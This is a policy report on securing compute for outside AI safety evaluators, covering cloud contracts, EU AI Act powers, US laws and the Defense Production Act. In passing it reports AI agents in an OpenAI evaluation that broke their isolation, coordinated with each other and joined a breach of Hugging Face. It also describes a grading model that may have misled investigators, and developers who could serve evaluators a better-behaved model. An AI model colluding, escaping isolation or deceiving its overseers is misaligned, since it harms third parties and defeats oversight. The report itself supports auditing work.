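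Even a large penalty can't produce chips, so the government may want a second supplier. A promise to help "if available" is no use in a shortage, because both suppliers are likely to run out together. Reserving a second set of 64 chips would bring the total annual bill to about $3 million. A standby arrangement could cost less. AWS and other providers already sell interruptible computing time, which they can take back when they need the capacity. The second supplier could sell time on the reserved chips this way and take it back when the evaluator needed them. The evaluator would have to keep its software and test files ready to run at both sites.

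Step-in rights let a customer take over a service when the supplier fails, and governments often include them in contracts for railways and other infrastructure. They are poorly suited to ordinary cloud services. AWS customers, for example, waive any right to enter AWS's premises or take possession of its servers. A smaller provider might agree to let another company operate a separate cluster, but lenders often have first claim on the chips and would need to consent. A simpler option would be for the government to buy the chips and pay a company to house them, since it would still own the hardware if there were a dispute over the building. Neither arrangement would help with case A.

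### Making service to evaluators a condition of government business

These clauses bind only companies willing to sign them. A government could go further and refuse to buy from any cloud provider or developer that won't also serve approved evaluators. No government appears to do this for AI evaluations, though the US has used this method in other areas.

Since 1992, drug makers have had to offer discounts to certain clinics and hospitals if they want Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover their medicines. The discount programme, called 340B, resembles the proposal for evaluators because a company must serve approved third parties to keep access to a large public market. It also shows how a supplier can formally comply while making the service harder to use. Drug makers restricted deliveries to outside pharmacies that worked with the clinics and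 hospitals, and two federal appeals courts held that the law allowed at least some such restrictions. A duty to serve evaluators would therefore need to specify quantities and delivery dates.

FedRAMP, the US government's security approval programme for cloud services, is closer in subject. Providers seeking approval generally have to let an independent assessor examine their service. The assessor checks what the government is buying, but an AI safety evaluator might need a provider's chips to study a model the government doesn't use.

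This difference affects whether the condition would be legal. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to its subject, and EU law has a similar rule. A ministry buying a chatbot could plausibly insist that independent evaluators get enough tokens to test it, but it would have more trouble requiring a company that hosts tax records to supply GPUs for research on someone else's model. In the US, the president can set purchasing policy to make government buying more economical and efficient, but several appeals courts blocked an attempt to use that power to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. An act of Congress would give the evaluator condition a firmer legal basis.

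Another objection is cost, since suppliers would probably raise their prices to cover the reserved capacity. A small cloud company might also be unable to set chips aside, and so lose government work to Amazon or Microsoft. To avoid that, the government could require each supplier to reserve compute worth a percentage of its contract. At 0.5%, a $100 million contract would provide $500,000 of compute, enough for nearly three case B studies at October's price. A $1 million contract would provide only $5,000, so the government might exempt small suppliers or let them pay into a common fund.

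The threat of losing government contracts also works only on companies that want them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that a developer may reject terms it considers unacceptable even when it could lose government work. Nvidia sells most of its chips to private companies, so a purchasing condition would give a government little direct influence over it. And if only one company can provide a service the government badly needs, officials may waive the condition for that company, even though it is the supplier they most want to bind.

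### Approving evaluators

Reserving capacity for evaluators, or requiring suppliers to serve them, means someone must decide who counts as an evaluator. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, propose security rules for outside testing of closed models. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all, including people from AI developers. Google supported the project.

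The framework by Hurel and colleagues matches security checks to the kind of access an evaluator receives. At the lowest level, the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies. The next level adds partial access to the model's internals, and the highest includes the weights and training data. They rate the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high. Ordinary queries carry a high risk that someone will bypass the safeguards and a medium risk that someone will copy the model by collecting its answers. Permission to alter the model's internals is the most dangerous overall.

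Before granting access, a developer would vet the evaluator and assess its security. The evaluator's staff would sign in with physical security keys, and their credentials would expire automatically when the test ended. The evaluator would have to report certain dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. In return, it would get legal protection for good-faith research. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for such access.

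By their logic, case A needs stricter checks than ordinary use of a model, particularly if the developer switches off safeguards, but lighter checks than a test in which the evaluator handles the weights. Case B falls outside their framework because it uses an open-weight model, so approval could focus on who the evaluator is, how it isolates its hacking tests and how it handles dangerous results.

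The framework deals mainly with model access, but compute is also worth stealing, as METR discovered in March 2026. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the check. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a developer, and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits, enough for six evaluations like case A.

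METR often saw heavy token use and frequent error messages, so the theft didn't stand out. The developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no growing bill to alert anyone, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attacker saw no sensitive information.

METR was generally careful about security. A month earlier, METR (2026) had described a system with strong sign-in requirements, approved devices and controls on which transcripts each researcher could read. The researcher's personal server was outside that system, so a certificate or questionnaire might well have missed the weakness. METR has since tightened its rules on using such machines, added spending alerts where possible and hired a security lead.

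A usage limit would have contained the loss. If the key for case A had allowed only the 3.3 billion tokens a day that the test needed, a thief could have taken about 70 billion in three weeks, worth roughly $64,000 at the lowest price estimate for Fable 5.2. An alert for use at unexpected hours could have reduced that further. Any government scheme that gives evaluators free compute should include both, because evaluators would not receive the bill that normally reveals a theft.

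Evaluators with access to the best models will also attract determined attackers. In May, METR learned that hackers, apparently motivated by money, were targeting it and might be looking for access to advanced models. They used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a route to unpublished evaluation data open to the internet, but found no sign that the hackers had used it.

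### Checking the cloud providers

Even a careful evaluator's data can be exposed if the provider fails to keep customers apart. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes SemiAnalysis's tests of "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. From April to July 2026, the firm extensively tested 32 clusters at 25 providers. On some, it could see information about other customers, read their data or break out of the software meant to contain its own programs. In the worst case, it used one customer account to run commands on another customer's system. It controlled both accounts so that nobody else was affected.

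At one provider, a monitoring account gave access to logs and usage figures for every customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. SemiAnalysis used flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. It told the providers, and says that each either confirmed a fix in writing or let the firm verify one. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers failed each test, so their findings show that serious failures occur but not how common they are. SemiAnalysis also rates cloud companies and has a reason to promote its tests.

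For an evaluator, a leak could expose working attack code or a developer's unreleased model. An intruder might also be able to change a model's replies, a risk Nanos and colleagues found at a company selling access to open-weight models from poorly separated machines. Altered replies could make a dangerous model look safe, and the evaluator might not notice.

These failures limit the choice of second supplier, because a cheap neocloud with spare chips is a poor backup if it can't protect the results. Nanos and colleagues report that leading AI developers tend to rent whole machines and restrict the provider's access to them. A government could require the same for evaluators and pay for an independent inspection before each reservation. This arrangement would probably cost more than shared servers, but one inspection could serve every evaluator on the contract.

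### Keeping approval open to critics

Security requirements can exclude critics even when the rules don't mention their views. A large evaluator can hire a security team, but a two-person research group may struggle to pay for an assessment. Suppliers have an interest in strict rules, and the developers who helped shape the RUSI framework would also be the subjects of the tests. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments or providing a secure environment for small groups to use.

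An independent panel could decide which evaluators qualify for the reserved capacity. The supplier shouldn't have the final say, and neither should a single government office, because ministers may have invested in the company under test or bought its products. The panel could publish its criteria, decide within a fixed time and give written reasons for a refusal. The supplier could object on specific grounds, such as a fake identity or an unsafe network, but would have to provide evidence. An evaluator's past findings wouldn't count against it, and neither would a plan to publish unwelcome results, as long as it left out dangerous details.

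Approval also has to last after an unwelcome report. Evaluators that depend on a company's goodwill have reason to be tactful even if nobody threatens them. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stands by its conclusions. METR also showed its account of the March theft to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. Neither example shows that a company suppressed a finding. But an evaluator with two years of guaranteed compute, which the supplier could withdraw only for a proven security breach, would have less reason to worry about offending anyone.

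The contract must also let evaluators speak publicly about the service. AWS's standard agreement forbids customers from making public statements about the agreement or their use of AWS's services. Read literally, that ban could stop an evaluator from telling the public that AWS had cut off its test.

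## Requiring AI developers to supply the computing power for their own audits

A contract protects the evaluator of a closed model only if the developer, the sole source of its tokens, agrees to sign it. A law could remove that choice by requiring developers to provide the compute for outside tests of their own models. Carmakers in Europe already have to submit new car models for crash tests. They only have to hand over the car, but an AI developer has to keep its machines running until the evaluator has finished.

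The load would be light. A model does roughly two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses 200 billion parameters at a time, the 100 billion tokens in case A need about

2 × 200 billion × 100 billion = 4 × 10²² calculations,

ignoring caching and the extra work of long conversations. The EU applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show that they don't belong in that class. For a model at that threshold, case A would need 0.4% as much computing as the training did.

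### Setting the amount

A law could require developers to supply a fixed number of tokens, but that number would soon be too low, because evaluators need more tokens as models take on longer tasks. It could require "adequate" compute, but then the developer would decide what is adequate until a regulator objected. Or it could entitle outside evaluators to as much compute as the developer's own testers get. That amount would grow with the developer's testing, but a developer that hardly tested its models would have to supply very little compute.

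A workable rule might combine a minimum with a right to ask for more. The regulator would set the minimum for each type of test. If the model's score was still rising when the tokens ran out, the evaluator could extend the unfinished runs. Suppose that the model in case A had solved 80 of the 200 tasks and was still improving. Adding 50 million tokens to each of the ten runs on the other 120 tasks would take

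120 × 10 × 50 million = 60 billion tokens.

The regulator would also need to set a maximum, or an evaluator could keep a model off the market by testing it forever.

The law must define a breach in terms that an evaluator can measure: tokens delivered each day, the exact model version and the speed of its replies. Speed matters because a developer could delay every run by slowing the replies, without refusing any requests. If 1% of the tokens are output, the model writes about 500,000 tokens in each run in case A, which takes nearly three hours at 50 tokens a second but 28 hours at five.

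A developer can benefit from that kind of delay when the review has a deadline. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, for instance, an unfinished review wouldn't stop the release. A better law would pause the deadline whenever the supply fell below the agreed level and forbid release until the evaluator had received its tokens. For models already on sale, the regulator would have to rely on fines or sales restrictions.

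### What the EU's Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU has come closest to imposing such a duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, developers promise their testing teams "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also promise the teams time to design, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as suitable for most risks and methods.

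The developer separately promises access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal calculations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access, time and compute on the same terms as the developer's own teams. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' exchanges with the model without their permission.

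The chapter does not put a number on "adequate", but evaluators can base an argument on its requirement that developers test a model at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it, for example by adjusting rate limits and the compute that the model can use while answering. If a criminal group could plausibly spend $91,000 on tokens for a hacking campaign, a test using $5,000 worth of tokens would fall short of that standard. The developer and the evaluator could still disagree about how much such a group could spend.

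A developer can also skip outside evaluation before release if the new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. The chapter suggests a public call open for 20 business days as one way to search. Because the developer judges the applicants, it could avoid scrutiny by setting its requirements high. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks were acceptable.

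Once the model is on sale, the developer must give enough independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, and must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It may not take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they don't deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or break the rules on user data and disclosure. Ordinarily it can delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These promises go further than the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, because evaluators get free tokens as well as keeping their accounts.

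Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, the part that matters to evaluators. Meta has not signed, so evaluators can't hold it to the code's commitments. It must still obey the AI Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

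Practice has lagged behind the code. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months after the Commission published the code. They also warn that rate limits can leave evaluators with too few runs for a statistically sound result. To make the code's vague standards more concrete, they propose three levels of access, from prompts and replies alone up to full access to a model's internals. The levels also cover information and time, but not compute.

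### The Commission's power to test a model itself

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model without an invitation from the developer. It can check whether the developer is obeying the act, if it can't tell from the developer's documents, or investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of national representatives, and it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

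The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules and deals with compute more directly than the code does. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must set a deadline and may set minimum requirements for "performance, latency and throughput". Latency is the delay before a reply, and throughput is the amount of work the service does in a given time. For case A, the Commission could therefore require 3.3 billion tokens a day from a named version of the model. It can ask for any access that the developer's own employees have, including the weights, and the developer may not impose limits that seriously hinder the test. The article on access doesn't settle who pays for the tokens.

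According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, a developer that fails to provide access risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with yearly sales of €30 billion could owe €900 million, thousands of times the cost of case A. The fine would come too late to save a 30-day test, because the Commission must first give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. The threat of keeping a model off the market is probably worth more to an evaluator than the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, and it can keep a model off the market if it finds initial evidence that the developer has broken the act and that serious harm could follow.

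The Commission has been able to use these powers to investigate and fine developers since August 2, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The detailed rules followed on August 10, according to the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, the office asked about independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients. This first known use of the new powers did not involve testing a model, but Mondaq describes an Article 92 evaluation as a possible next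 step if the answers are insufficient.

The Commission may also have too few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. Case A alone would produce 2,000 transcripts, and the unit has to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as hacking.

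### American laws and the White House commitments

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, the law that created CalCompute, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and describe any role outside evaluators played in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Governor Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required yearly outside audits. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires published safety plans and incident reports. Neither law entitles an evaluator to tokens or GPU-hours from a developer.

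Even the reporting rules have large gaps. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly and the breach happened during an evaluation.

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go further than the Gottheimer–Lawler bill by letting the Department of Energy demand a model's weights. The department owns some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it could then run case A without tokens from the developer, though it would have to keep the weights secure.

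The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On December 3 the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will hire their auditors before they know the standards. An auditor that signs in December without a token budget in its contract may find it hard to get one in February.

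Outsiders may never see such terms. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give the government new models to test before release. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that the announcement was gone from the department's website within a week and that officials did not immediately explain why.

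### Tokens without payment

For now, most evaluators of closed models depend on what developers choose to give them. METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, has received free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. By September 2026 it listed 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. It produced 12 of them, all on closed models, in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without any company's involvement, covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR also sometimes tests closed models after release without the developer's help, but its list suggests that working independently is much easier when the evaluator can run the model itself.

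The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much compute a willing developer can provide. OpenAI invited in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days there over three visits in July and August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research; both organizations are AI safety non-profits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

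OpenAI provided far too much evidence to read: about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. The investigators searched it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and then 400 million. The 100 billion tokens in case A would take 42 hours to process at the first rate and just over four hours at the last. A developer that can supply compute at this speed cannot plausibly call case A too large.

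More time and data changed the findings. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set of transcripts. The investigators substantially revised their account after each return visit. OpenAI did not have to extend the investigation, and a less cooperative company could have left the public with the first version.

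OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It had proposed one of the seven agreed questions, about whether the design of the hacking benchmark contributed to the agents' misconduct. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could not use the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues write that the cuts removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

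### How supplying the compute can bias an audit

A developer that supplies the compute for its own audit can influence the audit without editing the report, for example by setting a low token limit or taking a week to fix a faulty account. It can also learn from the evaluator's prompts which dangers the evaluator is looking for, and if it kept those prompts, it could train its next model to pass the same test. It could even recognise the evaluator's account and serve a better-behaved model, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly when they detected an emissions test. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor that sees only a model's answers may be unable to detect such a switch.

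European rules address developers' monitoring of evaluators. The code restricts what developers may do with evaluators' data, and the European Commission can order a developer to turn off its logs during an Article 92 evaluation. But an evaluator can't easily verify that the logs are off. Developers also have good reason to keep some logs, which help them detect stolen accounts like the one that cost METR $600,000 in credits. As a compromise, the developer could record only the number of tokens used, while an outside body held the full transcripts and released them if something went wrong.

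Free tokens usually give evaluators access to the developer's own model, which may not be a reliable judge of its own behavior. In the Hugging Face case, about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the investigators used to read the transcripts. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A duty to supply compute should therefore let evaluators take part of it as money or GPU-hours, so that they can grade the results with another developer's model or an open-weight one.

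Dependence on a developer may affect an evaluator's judgement even if the developer behaves well. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is unusual and makes the report more credible. If the law had required OpenAI to admit investigators, they would have had less reason to worry about whether it would invite the next ones.

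The Commission's independence rules might exclude evaluators with such ties. When it appoints an outside expert, it must consider any resources the expert shares with a developer and any contracts between them in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an appointment on these grounds. METR has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic within the past year, and a developer that disliked its methods could cite the free tokens as a conflict of interest. The rules give the Commission some discretion, which it will need because the evaluators with the most experience of closed models generally got it by working with developers.

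### Payment by developers or from a common fund

A financial audit can be sound even though the audited company pays for it and gives the auditors rooms to work in. The arrangement has sometimes failed badly, most famously at the energy company Enron, whose auditor approved misleading accounts. Congress responded in 2002 by tightening the rules, but still let companies pay their auditors. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors now chooses the auditor. Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee.

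Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors that could withdraw their accreditation. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

There is a good case for making developers pay, since they create the risk, profit from the model, and increase the bill with each model they release. They can also supply tokens for less than the list price, which includes their profit. But an accountant who has copied a company's books can finish the work elsewhere, whereas an AI evaluator needs the developer's machines until the last run is over. The developer therefore has leverage over the evaluator throughout the audit.

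A levy would separate the payment from the choice of evaluator. Each developer would pay into a fund, and a public body would use it to appoint evaluators. The sums are modest. If six developers each released four major models a year, and each model needed five tests the size of case A, the tokens would cost

6 × 4 × 5 × $91,000 ≈ $10.9 million a year.

Anthropic pays SpaceXAI about that much for a little over six hours of computing capacity. Large developers could easily afford the levy even if it also had to cover evaluators' salaries, which might well cost more than the tokens. The fund could also pay for tests of open-weight models, including the GPU-hours in case B.

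An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and their colleagues, a central fund paid a fixed fee to auditors randomly assigned to some factories, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the central fund. The AI case also differs because evaluators would still need tokens after getting access to a model, while pollution auditors could take their own readings once they were inside a factory.

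A fund can't buy tokens from a developer that won't sell them. A levy therefore works best alongside a duty to supply, with the developer providing the tokens and the fund paying for the evaluators' staff and any chips they control. The EU has a small precedent for public payment. Under rules published on EUR-Lex, the independent scientists who advise the AI Office should receive adequate pay for the tasks it gives them, at rates based on the Commission's own rules.

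### Case A under the existing arrangements

The existing arrangements would treat the hacking test in case A very differently:

| Arrangement | Amount of compute | Time allowed | If the developer supplies too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free tokens, as METR receives | Whatever the developer offers | Whatever the developer offers | The evaluator can publish a complaint |
| EU Code of Practice | "Adequate", with no figure | 20 business days, as an example | The AI Office can investigate under the AI Act |
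| Article 92 evaluation | The Commission can set a minimum speed | The Commission sets the deadline for access | A fine, or in urgent cases a ban on sale |
| White House commitments | Depends on the auditor's contract | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | The auditor can rely only on its contract |

Twenty business days allows 28 days of computing if the machines run at weekends. Case A would then need about 3.6 billion tokens a day, or 2.5 million a minute, which is one-sixteenth of the lowest limit that OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigators. Even in five days, the test would need only 14 million tokens a minute. With so little time, the hours needed to read the transcripts would limit the evaluator before a cooperative developer's capacity did.

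Article 92 is the only one of these arrangements that could force an unwilling developer to complete case A on time, but only the Commission can use it. A university or non-profit with good reason to suspect a model can alert the AI Office, but it can't demand the tokens itself, and neither can AISI. To give them a right of their own, a law would have to let approved evaluators apply directly to a regulator for an order. The regulator would need to decide within days, and its order would need to set the same terms on model version, quantity and speed as a contract for case A.

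## Compelling suppliers under the US Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act can make a private company accept an order it would rather refuse. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and the Pentagon uses it for roughly 300,000 orders a year. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to fill national defence orders before others. In a serious shortage, it also lets the president control who gets scarce goods and services. No administration is known to have used either power to get compute for an evaluator. Both powers expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them.

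### Placing a rated order

An order with this legal priority is called a rated order. The president has delegated the power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department, whose rules are in part 700 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025). Commerce lets certain other departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, place rated orders for approved programmes. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order, so the priority passes down the supply chain. Anyone else needs explicit permission from Commerce or one of those departments to place a rated order.

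Priority orders are rated either "DO" or "DX". DO orders go ahead of all unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. DX is for a small number of programmes that the defense secretary considers most urgent, so an AI evaluation would probably get DO. If two orders at the same level conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date or, if the dates are the same, the one it received first.

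Every rated order must include the rating, a code for the programme it supports, an authorised signature, a statement that the order is legally binding and a delivery date. "As soon as possible" doesn't count as a date. The buyer may not ask for more than it needs or for delivery earlier than it needs. A supplier's duty to accept depends on why it would rather not:

| Situation | What the supplier must or may do |
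|---|---|
| Ordinary customers have booked all the capacity | Must accept, and delay those customers if necessary |
| The supplier can't meet the date for some other reason | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| It has already accepted a rated order at the same or a higher level that needs the capacity | Must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet |
| The buyer won't or can't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment | May reject |
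| The supplier doesn't sell that item or service | May reject |
| The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years | May reject |
| A buyer other than the US government makes the same item or performs the same service itself | May reject |

Commerce can override any of these rejections by directing the supplier otherwise.

The supplier has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and must give written reasons if it refuses. The buyer can demand an answer within 12 hours if a disaster is imminent, or within six hours if one has already happened. These deadlines would help an evaluator in Krea's position, whose suppliers stopped replying.

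The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one, or impose different terms. The buyer still pays the market price, so a rated order doesn't help an evaluator that can't afford the chips.

Wilful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is far less than the $351,000 a supplier could gain by giving case B's chips to a buyer offering triple the price. The threat of prison is presumably more persuasive, and the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

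The Act protects suppliers from claims by customers whose orders they delay to comply with a rated order, even if a court later finds the rated order invalid. Those customers have little protection. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had taken over a steelmaker's entire production of steel plate during the First World War, and a company with a contract to buy some of it lost a profitable deal. The Supreme Court held that the government owed the company nothing. Similarly, if an evaluator had rented 64 chips in the ordinary way and the Pentagon needed them for a rated order, the provider could interrupt the evaluator's study without owing damages.

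### Whether evaluations qualify

Cloud computing is almost certainly a service that the Act covers. Title I applies to "materials, services, and facilities", and the *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define an item to include any "technical information, process, or service". Renting out chips and answering an evaluator's prompts both fit that definition. A cloud provider's best counterargument might be that the rules exclude certain emergency communications services, which come under a separate presidential order. But that exclusion fits rented GPUs poorly, since it applies more naturally to telephone networks. Energy is also outside the Commerce Department's authority, so a provider with idle chips and too little electricity would need help from the Energy Department.

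Whether a safety evaluation counts as national defence depends on the danger it tests for. The definition extends well beyond the armed forces to protecting critical infrastructure, meaning physical or computer systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. A test of whether a model can break into a power company's network fits this category. The definition also includes homeland security, which covers efforts to prevent terrorist attacks and reduce the country's vulnerability to them, such as testing whether a model can help make anthrax. A rated order would be much harder to justify for a study of whether a chatbot flatters its users or treats job applicants unfairly.

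The evaluation must also belong to a programme approved by the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the system but can't approve programmes, so it would have to persuade one of those three departments to approve its evaluations or treat them as part of an existing programme. The official list of programmes includes critical infrastructure protection, under Homeland Security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) revised the list to show more clearly which goods fall under Commerce and which under other departments.

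A rated order can also benefit a private evaluator. Most simply, Homeland Security could give an evaluator such as METR a rated contract to carry out an evaluation. METR would then have to use rated orders for the compute it needed, though it could leave the rating off a small order, generally one below $175,000, if the supplier would deliver on time anyway. Homeland Security could also order the chips itself and let METR use them. That would be safer for an evaluator that sells time on its own computers, because a supplier can reject a rated order from a private buyer that itself provides the service being ordered.

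The US government has used the Act to supply private companies before. During California's energy crisis in the early 2000s, the Clinton and Bush administrations used it to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to the state's utilities, according to the Associated Press. Some gas companies had wanted to cut off a utility that wasn't paying its bills. In 2022 President Joe Biden used the Act to get ingredients to makers of baby formula during a shortage. In both cases, though, officials were acting for the millions of people who depended on these companies.

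Evaluators have no right to this treatment, because the Act gives the power to compel suppliers to the president. A government that preferred not to know about a model's dangers could choose not to use it.

### Can a supplier keep its usage rules?

A supplier can reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". OpenAI might argue that its ban on unsolicited safety testing is one of those terms, because it applies to every customer. The rules prohibit suppliers from giving rated orders worse terms than other orders, but OpenAI would be offering the same terms.

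The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price, deposits and delivery, not how the customer uses the service. If usage rules counted, any company could escape the Act by banning government work in its standard contract. Commerce could also direct OpenAI to accept the order. But Commerce has only the powers Congress has granted it, and Title I covers priority, acceptance and performance without mentioning usage rules.

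No court has settled whether a supplier's usage rules still apply to work under a rated order, and the answer may depend on the rule. A requirement that evaluators prove their identity and isolate their hacking tests would probably stand, since it makes the work safer without preventing it. A court would have more reason to set aside a ban on the tests themselves, since that would defeat the purpose of the order. AWS's right to suspend a customer whose activity could harm others falls between these two cases. AWS could accept a rated order in good faith and then use that right to stop the work.

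Commercial terms are a clearer problem for evaluators. If a cloud company regularly sells its chips on three-year contracts with a 30% deposit, a rated order doesn't oblige it to offer a six-week contract. Under the rules, a buyer that needs less than the supplier's minimum quantity may place a rated order for that minimum. For case B, that could mean a three-year contract at about $4 million. A rated order can get an evaluator past the waiting list, but the evaluator may still have to buy far more computing time than its study needs.

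### A rated order for case B

Suppose a newly released open-weight model seems unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems. Homeland Security decides that testing it falls under its critical infrastructure programme and gives an evaluator a contract with a DO rating. The evaluator sends a cloud provider a rated order for 64 H100s, to run continuously for 42 days from a stated date.

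The provider may take 15 working days to reply, which is three weeks for a company that closes at weekends. The rules count any day the recipient is open for business as a working day, so a provider that sells chips every day of the week arguably has only 15 calendar days.

If the provider has 64 chips free, it supplies them. If ordinary customers have taken them all, it must delay some of their orders and can't refuse the evaluator because it is sold out. But if the Pentagon already has a DO order for the same chips, the provider must offer the evaluator the earliest date on which they will be free. If the provider needs more hardware, it must place a rated order with Nvidia, but a US rating can't compel the factories in Taiwan that make Nvidia's most advanced chips.

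The order would cost the market price, about $175,000 at October's rate, if the provider rented out chips for as little as six weeks. Including a three-week wait for an answer, the study would take nine weeks.

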